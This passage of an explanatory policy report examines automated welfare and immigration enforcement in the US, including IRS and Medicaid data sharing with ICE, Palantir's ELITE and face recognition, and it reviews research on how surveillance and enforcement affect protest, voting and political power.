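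Having a human in the process did not prevent harm in any of these countries. Dutch officials checked each high-scoring application, and HMRC staff suspended every payment by hand. A human check does little unless the person has the information, time and permission to disagree with the computer.

### How often such systems fail

Known scandals can't show how often automated enforcement fails, because people study these systems for their failures. If eight systems become scandals, the scandal rate is 4% in a country that runs 200 systems and 80% in a country that runs ten, but the list of scandals looks the same in both.

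The list is skewed in both directions. A fraud filter that works without incident rarely prompts a Royal Commission or a newspaper series, so failure looks more common than it is. But a bad system stays off the list if the people it harms don't complain or don't know that software was involved. MiDAS made tens of thousands of false accusations before anyone outside the legal clinics took much notice, and there is no reason to think every such system has been found.

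The same problem makes it harder to identify common causes. HMRC's pilot also came with a savings estimate, suspended payments first and made claimants prove their case, and nobody called it a scandal. If most benefit checks share these features, finding them in every scandal does little to explain what went wrong. Researchers would need to compare failed systems with similar ones that didn't fail.

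Auditors could start by choosing systems at random and checking a sample of the people each one flagged. Britain's public register of government algorithms had 125 entries in April 2026, all but nine published since the start of 2025. The DWP withheld information from 17 fields in the entry for its advances model, saying the details could help fraudsters, and Trendall reports that outsiders have no formal way to challenge such omissions. An auditor with legal access to the missing details could still measure error rates for the systems on the register, but not for any that departments have left off it.

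## Service records in US immigration enforcement

HMRC used border records to check who was entitled to a benefit. In the United States, records have also moved the other way, from tax and health agencies to the officers who deport people. This is data reuse, which means using records for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. In 2025 and 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) obtained addresses from tax files and personal details from Medicaid files. It also began using software that shows possible targets on a map and a phone app that identifies people by their faces.

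| Step | System or agreement | Start | Legal position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get tax addresses | IRS–ICE agreement | 2025 | Agreement stands, but courts have blocked the way the IRS carried it out |
| Get health records | Medicaid agreement between CMS and ICE | July 2025 | In 22 states, a court allows only basic details of certain immigrants |
| Join the records | ELITE, made by Palantir | June 2025 | In use, subject to the limits on the data |
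| Identify a person | Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app | By June 2025 | In use |
| Stop or arrest | Street patrols and arrests without warrants | Long-standing powers | Injunctions in Oregon and Southern California, both under appeal |

### Tax addresses

After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax information, Congress barred the IRS from sharing it except under strict conditions. One exception lets the IRS give addresses to officials investigating non-tax crimes. The officials must ask in writing and supply the taxpayer's name and address. The IRS can send the information only to people "personally and directly engaged" in the case. Overstaying a visa is generally a civil violation, not a crime, so the exception doesn't cover everyone ICE wants to deport.

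In February 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Homeland Security wanted 700,000 immigrants' addresses, an article cited in the D.C. Circuit's *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026). The IRS and ICE then signed an agreement on such requests. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes the exchange that followed:

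1. ICE sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people.
2. The IRS looked for taxpayers with the same details. About 90% of the matches came from comparing names and taxpayer identification numbers.
3. For those matches, the IRS didn't compare ICE's address with its own. ICE only had to put a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, as if it were a ZIP code.
4. The IRS disclosed 47,289 last known addresses, and one ICE employee received them.

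ICE had to supply an address for each person whose address it wanted from the IRS. This requirement stops an agency from sending in a list of names and getting back a directory. Some entries in ICE's file read "Unknown Address" or had no street name. The IRS estimated that fewer than 5% of the 47,289 people, or at most about 2,400, had incomplete addresses in the file. Those requests were defective, but the addresses that the IRS sent back may still have been right.

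The IRS found a match for less than 4% of the people on ICE's list. Many of the others may never have filed a return, or ICE may have had the wrong numbers for them.

In February 2026, the appeals court for the District of Columbia refused to block the IRS's agreement to share taxpayer information with immigration authorities, because tax law lets the IRS disclose addresses in response to a valid request. In September it upheld a November 2025 injunction against the procedure the IRS had used to share the information. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The rulings are consistent because the agreement repeated the legal conditions for disclosure and the procedure skipped them. According to FedScoop,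 the judges also warned that officials who wilfully disclose tax information face civil and criminal penalties.

A separate injunction issued in Massachusetts in February 2026 forbids ICE to look at or use the addresses it already has. The government appealed, and the appeals court scheduled arguments for 7 October. According to Thomson Reuters, the government says that tax law requires the IRS to hand over addresses when it receives a valid request.

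### Medicaid files

Immigrants without legal status can't enrol in federal Medicaid, but it pays hospitals for treating some of them in an emergency. States report those payments to CMS, so an emergency room visit can put someone's address in a federal database. CMS used to tell applicants that it wouldn't use their immigration status for immigration enforcement.

In July 2025 CMS agreed to give selected ICE employees direct access to that database for renewable two-month periods. They could see names, addresses, Social Security numbers, ethnicity and race, among other data, according to *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The agreement did not limit their access to noncitizens' records.

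Twenty-two states sued over the sharing of their Medicaid data with ICE in *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025). In December 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services could share some of it. Under immigration law, federal agencies' records on the identity and location of noncitizens "shall be made available" to Homeland Security on request, so Chhabria let ICE have addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, immigration status and Medicaid numbers, but only for people in the country unlawfully. He barred the sharing of health records and of data on citizens and lawful residents. The order doesn't protect patients in the other 28 states.

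The states had argued that patients relied on the old promises. ICE had considered this and given the reliance of people in the country unlawfully "little to no weight". Chhabria wrote that the agencies' documents were "hardly masterpieces" but met the law's undemanding standard.

The order may be difficult to follow. According to KFF, the version of the database available to researchers has no marker for people without legal status. The closest category is people who qualify only for emergency care, but it includes some green-card holders in their first five years of that status. KFF expected it to include more lawful immigrants from October 2026, when refugees and other groups lose eligibility for full Medicaid. CMS may have better data than researchers do. If it doesn't, it could share almost nothing under a strict reading of the order, because Chhabria told it to withhold any data that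 it couldn't separate from lawful residents' records.

CMS did not follow the order. In January 2026 it sent ICE a file with data on millions of people, including many in the country legally, and a file on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens. ICE passed the larger file to Palantir, a data-analysis company that makes software for the agency, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Chhabria paused the sharing in late May.

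Deleting the data was difficult. In July the government admitted that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same file again. ICE deleted the new copy, but a wider search a day later found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE official told the court that the agency couldn't promise it had found every version. Palantir says it has purged its copy. When the states asked for proof, the government said that someone had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the chat no longer contained it.

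*California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's) reports that Chhabria ruled on 3 September that ICE can't have data on people with valid visas. He was also sceptical about giving it data on people with temporary protection from deportation, and told the two sides to draft an agreement that protects those people.

The courts have treated tax and health records differently largely because Congress did. Congress set detailed conditions for sharing addresses from tax records, but gave Homeland Security a broad right to other agencies' records on noncitizens. Judges have enforced the existing conditions without adding new ones, so other benefit records may be easier to reuse than tax returns. In September 2026 a New York judge refused to block a health department plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies, according to Law360's *NY Judge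 Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. The nonprofits that sued hadn't shown that recipients faced irreparable harm.

### Putting targets on a map

Palantir makes ICE's main targeting tool, Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE). Much of the argument about it mixes three kinds of evidence.

According to The Washington Post's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government*, ICE disclosed that it began using ELITE in June 2025. The system uses generative AI to extract addresses from documents such as handwritten rap sheets and warrants. ICE said that officers review the results and that ELITE isn't meant to be the "primary basis for enforcement actions". That phrase closely resembles OMB's test for high-impact AI, so it supports keeping the tool out of that category. A second Palantir system translates, summarises and sorts messages to ICE's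 tip line.

Leaked documents and testimony reveal more. *‘ELITE’*, from the technology news site 404 Media, describes a map of potential deportation targets. An officer can open a file on each person and see a "confidence score" for their current address. The addresses come from the health department and other sources, and ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could live. The site later published a version of the software's instructions in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. The documents and testimony are good evidence of what the software can do, but they don't show how often officers use it or how many arrests follow.

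ELITE combines records from several agencies, but no public evidence shows that it contains all of the government's data, or anything close to it. This only partly supports EFF, which had warned that the administration would merge the government's information into a single searchable system run by AI, and says ELITE is the first evidence that this has happened. Court filings confirm that Palantir received Medicaid data on millions of people, but they don't show that this data went into ELITE.

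A tool like this can be useful even if many of its addresses are wrong. Suppose a neighbourhood has 200 people on the map and each address has a 30% chance of being right. An officer who knocks on one door will usually not find the person listed, but about 60 of the 200 probably do live at their listed addresses. That may be accurate enough for an agency planning a large operation. The errors harm the neighbours, because officers who arrive without a reliable address for anyone are likely to question whoever is around.

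ICE is also expanding its case management software. In 2025 it announced a $30 million contract with Palantir, running through 2027, for a platform called ImmigrationOS to "track immigrants' movements" (Fortune, 2026). The contract establishes the platform's purpose and price, but not whether it works. Information on people in ICE's files can also reach the systems that screen travellers at the border, as Kimery (2026) shows from Maine court records in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*.

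### Face recognition in the street

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that returns a name when an officer scans someone's face or fingerprints. Border officers had previously used this kind of technology mainly at ports of entry. A leaked June 2025 email told ICE's deportation staff to use the app on people they couldn't identify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Homeland Security's inventory now lists the app.

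The app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). That is several times the US population, so many people must appear more than once. Bloomberg reports that agents have used the images while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

A larger database makes wrong matches more likely. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people only once in every 10 billion comparisons. If an officer scans someone who isn't in the database, and the app compares that face with 1.2 billion images, about 11% of such scans will produce at least one wrong match. The app may search a smaller set, which would reduce errors, but a blurred photo taken in the street would increase them.

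In the best-documented error, a Customs and Border Protection official testified that ICE's facial recognition app gave two different names for one detained woman. Both were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. One case can't establish the app's error rate, but ICE could settle the question by publishing it. The case still matters because ICE has described the app's results as a "definitive" finding about a person's immigration status. An officer who believes that has little reason to look at the documents a person offers.

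ICE also wants to give its face recognition to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). Techdirt is a technology blog hostile to the agency. If the plan goes ahead, officers could check people's faces against immigration records during ordinary traffic stops.

### Stops and arrests

Much immigration enforcement doesn't start with a record. In October 2026 Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong ordered federal agents in Los Angeles and six surrounding counties to stop detaining people without reasonable suspicion that they had broken immigration law. The evidence included patrols with no specific targets, text messages with racial slurs, and Latino citizens' accounts of agents disregarding their proof of citizenship. The ruling is preliminary, and the government has appealed (Matthews, 2026, *Judge blocks ICE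 racial profiling stops in California*).

A judge in Oregon ruled in February 2026 that agents must stop making arrests without warrants unless the person is likely to escape (Rush, 2026, *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon*). The government appealed that April (Yoder, 2026, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*).

These cases support the best argument for targeting software. An agent with a name, a photo and a reliable address has less excuse to stop people for how they look. Good data could therefore make enforcement less discriminatory, but only if agents used it instead of patrolling. ICE's reported use of ELITE to choose neighbourhoods suggests that agents can also use such data to direct patrols.

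### Money, staff and the part AI plays

Officials have said little about results. Homeland Security says its technology helps to catch gang members, child sex offenders and murderers while respecting privacy, but its statement gives no numbers. The Washington Post could not tell from agencies' disclosures how well used any of their AI tools are. Without a count of arrests that began with a tax address, a Medicaid file or a face scan, nobody outside the agency can tell how much these sources add to enforcement.

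Reported AI use has grown. ICE listed 51 uses of AI in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and Customs and Border Protection listed 83, according to Nextgov. The Washington Post counted 151 uses across Homeland Security that concerned immigration or the border, or came from the immigration and customs agencies. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting by the agencies.

ICE's new funding is far larger than its spending on surveillance technology. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend by September 2029, on top of a regular budget of roughly $10 billion a year. About $45 billion of the new money was for detention. Homeland Security said in January 2026 that ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. The ImmigrationOS contract equals about 0.04% of the new money. Techdirt puts ICE's spending on private surveillance companies in the hundreds of millions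 of dollars, but even $750 million would be only 1% of the new money.

| Part of the process | What AI does | What would remain without AI |
|---|---|---|
| IRS addresses | Nothing | All of it, since the IRS compared names and numbers |
| Medicaid files | Nothing that the agreement mentions | Direct access to the database |
| ELITE | Reads documents to find addresses | The map, the personal files and other agencies' addresses |
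| Tip line | Summarises and sorts tips | Staff reading the tips |
| Mobile Fortify | Matches faces | Identity documents and questions |
| Arrest and detention | Nothing | Officers, vehicles and detention space |

(It isn't clear whether AI produces ELITE's confidence score. A few fixed rules, such as trusting newer records more, could also do it.)

Face recognition is the only step in immigration enforcement that would disappear without AI. In the other steps, AI saves staff time. The controversial sharing of tax and Medicaid data came from a change in government policy in 2025, and would have been possible with the databases of twenty years ago. AI also makes old paper records worth collecting, because software can now read handwritten warrants that officers had no time to open.

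This case is therefore weaker evidence about AI than its critics suggest, and stronger evidence about how quickly a government can repurpose its records. A service agency's records can be used for enforcement if they contain current addresses, even if the agency built nothing for that purpose.

### Avoided clinics and tax returns

The best available estimates of how people responded come from a 2025 survey of immigrants by KFF and the *New York Times*. It found that 51% of immigrant adults were very or somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration agencies. The table shows the percentage who said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration-related concerns.

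| Group | Avoided care |
|---|---|
| All immigrant adults | 14% |
| Parents | 20% |
| Likely undocumented adults | 48% |

These figures probably overstate how much data sharing had led people to avoid care by then. KFF asked about immigration concerns in general, which include the fear of meeting an officer at the hospital, and the administration had ended protections against immigration enforcement in places such as clinics. But the effect of data sharing may have grown since, because KFF carried out the survey before CMS gave public notice of its new policy in November 2025. The survey also doesn't show whether people skipped a check-up or stayed at home with chest pains.

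Researchers could use Chhabria's order to separate the effect of data sharing from that of raids. They could compare emergency visits by immigrants in the 22 states that sued with visits elsewhere, before and after December 2025. The comparison would be imperfect because few patients know whether their state sued, and CMS broke the order within weeks. But if data sharing frightens people more than raids do, visits should have fallen less in states where patients heard about the protection.

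KFF Health News' *With ICE Using Medicaid Data, Hospitals and States Are in a Bind* describes a dilemma for hospitals. Warning patients that ICE might obtain their addresses could keep sick people away, but saying nothing leaves patients to take a risk they don't know about. States complain that every new breach makes it harder to reassure patients that their records are safe. Families can lose care even if ICE has no interest in them. A citizen child, for example, may miss out on Medicaid because a parent doesn't want to put the family's address on a form.

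The effect on tax filing is more uncertain. A group of Members of Congress (2026) argued in a court brief that Congress protected tax information partly to encourage people to pay voluntarily. The IRS gives tax numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number so that they can file. Immigrants who file this way give the IRS their home address, so those who fear deportation have a reason to stop filing.

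The cost to the Treasury depends on who stops filing. Employers deduct tax from wages, so an employee who doesn't file has usually paid most of it already and may lose a refund, in which case the government would gain slightly. Self-employed people have little or no tax taken out in advance. If 50,000 of them each stopped paying $4,000 a year, the Treasury would lose $200 million a year, or more than $4,000 for each of the 47,289 addresses the IRS disclosed. The IRS could replace this guess with a real figure by publishing how many returns people with those tax numbers file each year.

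Avoidance also makes the records less useful to ICE, because people who stop seeing doctors or filing tax returns no longer update their addresses. The research version of the Medicaid database is already almost two years old when researchers get it. ICE would gain less from each new copy, while people who stayed away would still go without care.

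## Studies of how enforcement and surveillance change political power

Fear of deportation keeps some immigrants away from clinics even though no one has arrested them. Researchers have looked for similar effects on politics, for example by studying whether surveillance stops protests and whether people vote less after contact with the police. Nearly all of this research is observational, meaning the researchers didn't choose whom the state watched or punished. Places that buy surveillance systems differ in other ways from places that don't, as do people the police arrest from people they leave alone, and much of the argument is about whether those differences explain the results.

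### Surveillance in place of welfare

The most direct evidence that a government can substitute surveillance for services comes from China, and it mostly predates AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that people hide their hatred of a dictator's regime, so the police can't tell the few who might organise a protest from the many who only grumble. The dictator can keep the grumblers at home by spending on things everyone values, such as welfare and support for farmers. If surveillance makes the organisers easy to find, arresting them is cheaper. Xu therefore predicted that better surveillance would bring more arrests and slower growth in general spending.

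Xu studied China's Golden Shield, a national police programme. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations, so that the police would know when a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing. The second phase added street cameras. Counties got the systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had them with changes in counties still waiting for them.

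| Outcome | Difference in counties with the system |
|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 4% to 12% higher |
| Known political prisoners | About 0.1 more per county each year, against an average of 0.13 |
| Welfare spending | About 31 million yuan less per county |
| Spending on agriculture | About 10 million yuan less per county |
| Spending on education | No clear difference |

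Welfare spending still rose in counties with the system, but more slowly than elsewhere. The number of political prisoners nearly doubled, which amounts to only about 60 more a year across all 660 counties in the camera pilots. The real number is presumably higher, because the human rights groups that compiled the lists of prisoners must have missed some cases. By 2017 the gap between counties with and without the system had closed, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because dissidents had learned to hide.

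The weakest point is the choice of counties. For the first phase, Xu relied on about 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) that the police ministry had praised for finishing early. Local leaders this keen on surveillance may have been planning to spend more on policing anyway. When Xu gave more weight to comparison counties whose spending had followed the same path beforehand, the rise in security spending was still about 7%. However, the data end only two years after the first phase ended.

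Counties with the new street cameras also had slower growth in grain and oilseed production. Xu reads this as a sign that officials were neglecting farmers, but counties that were urbanizing would show the same slowdown. Xu controlled for the size of local farming and industry, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Face recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies AI directly. It combines 9,267 news reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and picks out the contracts with face recognition companies. Its results describe the software of about a decade ago.

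Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something usually varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the software worked. Police buy it where people protest, so a simple comparison would make it look as if face recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, since thunder and heavy rain affect whether people gather, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They estimated how much unrest the weather alone would produce in each place, then checked whether weather that favors protest had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

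| What local agencies had bought more of | Change in the effect of protest weather |
|---|---|
| Face recognition for the police | 25% smaller |
| Face recognition and cameras for the police | About 60% smaller |
| Cameras alone | No clear change |
| Face recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 5% smaller, which could be chance |

Each row compares places one standard deviation apart. Weather that would normally lead to four extra incidents would lead to about three in a place with one standard deviation more police AI.

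Officials don't control the weather, but they did choose how much AI to buy, and places that bought a lot may have been getting better at preventing protests in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked some of these possibilities and found that neither past unrest nor the career prospects of local leaders changed the effect of the weather. The comparison with hospitals and schools was meant to rule out the idea that well-run cities simply buy more technology, but it is weaker than it looks. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap between police AI and other AI is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and researchers usually want a ratio of about two. The measure of unrest also depends on news reports, so a government that became better at keeping protests out of the news would appear to have fewer of them.

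Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits were hired for desk jobs. This matters for the concentration of power because a government that needs fewer people on the street to control a crowd also has fewer people who might refuse to do it.

The study gives conflicting figures on whether China buys more AI for enforcement than for services. The text gives 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies and 6,557 with other public bodies. But the table of averages implies about 13,800 security contracts and 18,700 others, which would mean fewer contracts for enforcement than for services.

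### What later studies add

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, examines the effects of cameras and face recognition separately. It used computer vision on 8.2 million street-view images to map China's cameras, then compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. They reduced protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. This fits the earlier finding that cameras without face recognition did little. Here too, cities chose how much face recognition to buy, so other differences between them may explain some of the pattern.

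People also have to act on the software's output. Chinese cities divide neighbourhoods into grids and employ workers to watch households and settle disputes. According to research published by the Social Science Research Council, many neighbourhoods score these workers each month on a ten-point scale, with the biggest deductions for letting a resident's complaint grow into collective action.

*Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) summarises a study in which the sociologist Han Zhang and colleagues examined 51,611 government contracts. Some cities track grid workers through their phones and require live photos to prove they are on patrol. Those cities had significantly fewer protests. Cities that buy tracking software may also manage their staff better in other ways, so the software may not explain the whole difference. Local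 officials' ability to quietly neglect their work has long limited rulers, and if Zhang is right, digital tools weaken that limit.

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two surveillance pilots that happened to coincide with national surveys. People followed everyday rules more closely after the pilots began, but the effect faded as they got used to being watched and reconsidered the risk of breaking the rules.

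Many people also like the cameras. Feng, Ma and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with more of them. To test whether the cameras caused this, they relied on differences in how many camera manufacturers cities already had, since cities with more manufacturers installed more cameras. Cities with more manufacturers may also differ in other ways that affect crime. People in cities with more cameras were more satisfied with the government, felt safer and worked longer hours, particularly women. But the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* describes a study in which cameras made migrants feel safer only if they had strong social ties.

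Popularity makes surveillance more useful to a ruler. The Rutgers (2022) listing for a talk by Xu describes experiments in which both digital surveillance and human informers discouraged people from participating in politics. Xu argues that digital surveillance can spread quickly without much resistance because it is less intrusive.

### Selling surveillance abroad

Within two years of winning a police contract after unrest, a Chinese firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and its chance of starting to export had tripled.

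In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese firms made 250 of them and American firms made 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest raised the chance of a deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies didn't buy more after unrest.

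Elections became less free in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese systems during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think leaders who want more control buy surveillance systems and weaken elections at the same time, and they don't claim that the software caused the decline. Elections got worse by a similar amount in countries that bought American systems during unrest, though that estimate is less certain.

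Only one of 21 heavy buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light buyers. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

### Self-censorship in democracies

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much of people's internet use the agency could see. Researchers could then compare what people did online before and after many of them learned they might be watched. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "dirty bomb", fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for terms people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by a few per cent.

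Both studies compare the months before and after one event, so anything else that changed that summer could have affected the results. Interest in terrorism may have been fading anyway after the Boston Marathon bombing in April. But the drops were sudden, and Marthews and Tucker also found them outside the United States.

People who avoid pages about car bombs may also avoid pages about, say, military policy, which would be a greater loss to democracy. Nobody had threatened these readers, and almost none of them were likely to attract an investigator's attention. That suggests a government can discourage lawful behaviour without intending to.

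Long exposure to surveillance may do more damage. Economists compared neighbouring East German counties and found that those where the Stasi, the secret police, had used more informers had lower trust and lower election turnout long after the regime fell. This may not apply to software, because the informers were friends and colleagues, and people who learn that a friend reported them have good reason to stop trusting others.

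Democracies can also react against surveillance. Xu points out that Congress restricted the government's collection of phone records in 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks. Chinese dissidents have no similar way to shut down the Golden Shield.

### Voting after contact with the police

The political scientists Vesla Weaver and Amy Lerman argued in 2010 that contact with the criminal justice system teaches people to stay away from government. They used two large American surveys and controlled for people's backgrounds and earlier behaviour. The probability of voting was about 8% lower among people the police had stopped and questioned, and about 22% lower among people who had served time. People with more serious contact also trusted the government less and took part in fewer civic groups. In a 2012 summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Weaver and Lerman recommended using alternatives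 to prison for minor offences and quickly restoring former prisoners' rights.

People who end up in prison often didn't vote beforehand, which makes it hard to tell how much prison itself reduces voting. *Does incarceration reduce voting?* (Hendry, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) used official Pennsylvania records instead of surveys and compared prisoners with increasingly similar people. As the comparison improved, the estimated effect of prison on voting shrank, and in some versions of the analysis it disappeared.

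Short jail terms have a clearer effect on voting than prison terms do. A large Texas county assigns minor criminal cases to courtrooms at random, and some courtrooms jail more people than others. First-time defendants who were jailed because of their courtroom assignment were several percentage points less likely to vote in the next election. The drop was concentrated among Black defendants. Jail probably has the clearer effect because many people facing a first minor charge still vote, so their turnout can fall.

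Traffic tickets resemble what an enforcement model usually produces. Jonathan Ben-Menachem and Kevin Morris (2023) matched tickets with voting records in Hillsborough County, Florida, and found that drivers voted less after the police stopped them. Turnout fell more among Black drivers at first, but it also recovered more over time. But Hannah Walker, a political scientist, has found that Americans who think the police treat their group unfairly can become more politically active.

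None of this research covers automated letters or risk scores. Random tax audits change how much tax people pay for at least 14 years afterward, but nobody seems to have checked whether they change how people vote.

### Elections after a benefits scandal

Voters punished the governments behind the two largest benefits scandals less than you might expect. In May 2019, Australians re-elected the government that ran Robodebt, six months before the test case that ended its income averaging. In the Netherlands, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained a seat and finished first in the March 2021 election, two months after his government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who helped expose the scandal, later founded a party that promised better government. It won 20 of the 150 seats in 2023 and lost them all two years later.

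Trust in Dutch politics fell steeply in 2021, but lockdowns and record-long coalition talks happened in the same year. No study seems to have separated the effect of the childcare benefits scandal from the effects of these events. Any effect on how the affected parents voted would barely show in national election results, because the 40,000 recognised victims are only about 0.3% of Dutch voters. Elections are also a poor safeguard against this kind of harm because so few voters suffer it.

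Michigan would be a better place to look, because American states keep records of who voted in each election, and Michigan's unemployment agency has a list of tens of thousands of people whom its software wrongly accused of fraud. Researchers could compare the accused people's turnout before and after the accusation with that of other claimants.

### Enforcement against powerful people

Enforcement can also take power away from people who have too much of it. In 2003 Brazil's federal auditors began choosing towns by public lottery, examining how the towns had spent federal money and publishing the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared towns audited just before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt towns audited afterwards. Where auditors had found two corrupt violations, publishing the report before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage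 points. The effect was larger in towns with a local radio station to spread the news. In a later study with Eric Avis, they found that an audit reduced a town's future corruption by about 8%.

AI could probably do better than the lottery at choosing towns to audit. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model on Brazilian town budgets and the results of past audits. In their simulation, it found almost twice as many corrupt towns as the lottery for the same number of audits. But mayors can't accuse a lottery of targeting the opposition, as they could with a model.

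In China, a program called Zero Trust searched more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that it had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Without a comparison group, it isn't clear how many of them ordinary investigators would have caught. The program covered only about 1% of the country, and some local governments had already switched it off, partly because it made officials uncomfortable. Protesters can't do the same with face recognition, which fits the idea that AI enforcement lasts longest against people who can't resist it.

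Governments also use AI to target polluters. The US environmental agency, for example, has a model for choosing which sites to inspect. In Bangladesh, Jihyeon Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a model to find brick kilns in satellite images. About three quarters of the kilns stood illegally within a kilometre of a school. Mapping kilns this way makes it harder for inspectors to claim they didn't know about one, though it doesn't close any by itself.

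Tax enforcement can make people more politically active. Jonathan Weigel studied a campaign in which the provincial government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods of Kananga, a Congolese city. Property tax compliance rose by about 11 percentage points from almost nothing, and residents of those neighbourhoods were about 5 points more likely to attend a town meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Paying tax seems to have made them feel entitled to a say in how officials spent it. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most of the studies of police contact. But the campaign involved no AI, and the collectors visited everyone in a neighbourhood instead of singling out suspects, which may matter a great deal.

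### From autocracies to democracies

Cameras do little on their own, but they become powerful when software can identify people and officials can act on the result. This technical lesson from China probably applies everywhere, including in democracies, where police can buy the same tools.

A democratic government is usually not free to detain an organiser before a protest. Chinese police can do this to people who have committed no ordinary crime. In a democracy, a court would normally release them and newspapers would report the detention. That protection depends on courts and reporters continuing to work. The weak democracies in the export study behaved like the autocracies, and American immigration agents have already used face recognition while detaining protesters.

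Xu's finding about welfare should apply less well to democracies. In Xu's theory, a dictator spends on welfare partly because it is hard to know who is angry. Elected governments learn this from elections and the press, and they also have to worry about losing the votes of people who would never riot. A democracy that gets better surveillance therefore has no obvious reason to spend less on welfare.

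No study seems to directly compare the political effects of AI used for enforcement with those of AI used for public services. *AI-tocracy* comes closest by comparing police AI with AI for hospitals and schools, but that comparison measures only unrest.

Older research on programs that didn't use AI suggests that how officials treat people could have a large effect on their political participation. The political scientist Joe Soss (1999) compared Americans receiving cash welfare for poor families with those receiving disability insurance. Welfare caseworkers had a lot of discretion and often treated claimants with suspicion, while disability insurance had clearer rules and fewer intrusive checks. Welfare recipients were less likely to vote than similar people and often concluded that complaining to any part of government was pointless. Disability recipients did not show the same pattern.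 The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Evidence from a randomised study is consistent with this. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places on Medicaid, and Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that gaining coverage raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7%. They found no effect in later elections, when the gap in coverage between winners and losers was smaller.

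Researchers could make a closer comparison with records that already exist. The IRS has audited some taxpayers at random, and in a separate experiment it sent randomly chosen people a simpler letter about a tax credit they hadn't claimed. If the IRS let researchers match both groups with state voting records, they could see whether the audits reduced voting and whether the letter increased it.

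## Arguments about more capable AI and concentrated power

The benefit scandals mostly involved simple software, and the best studies of police face recognition describe systems that are now old. People who worry about AI and concentration of power are usually thinking further ahead, to a time when AI can do most of the work that governments now need large staffs for. Their argument has five steps:

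1. Rulers have always needed many people to collect taxes, police streets and run offices.
2. Those people can refuse an order, leak it or drag their feet.
3. AI can do a growing share of their work.
4. Fewer people therefore have to agree before a government uses its power.
5. If governments automate enforcement before services and oversight, the state's reach will grow faster than citizens' ability to check it.

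Nobody can test the whole argument yet, but parts of it rest on history that researchers can check.

### Why rulers need people

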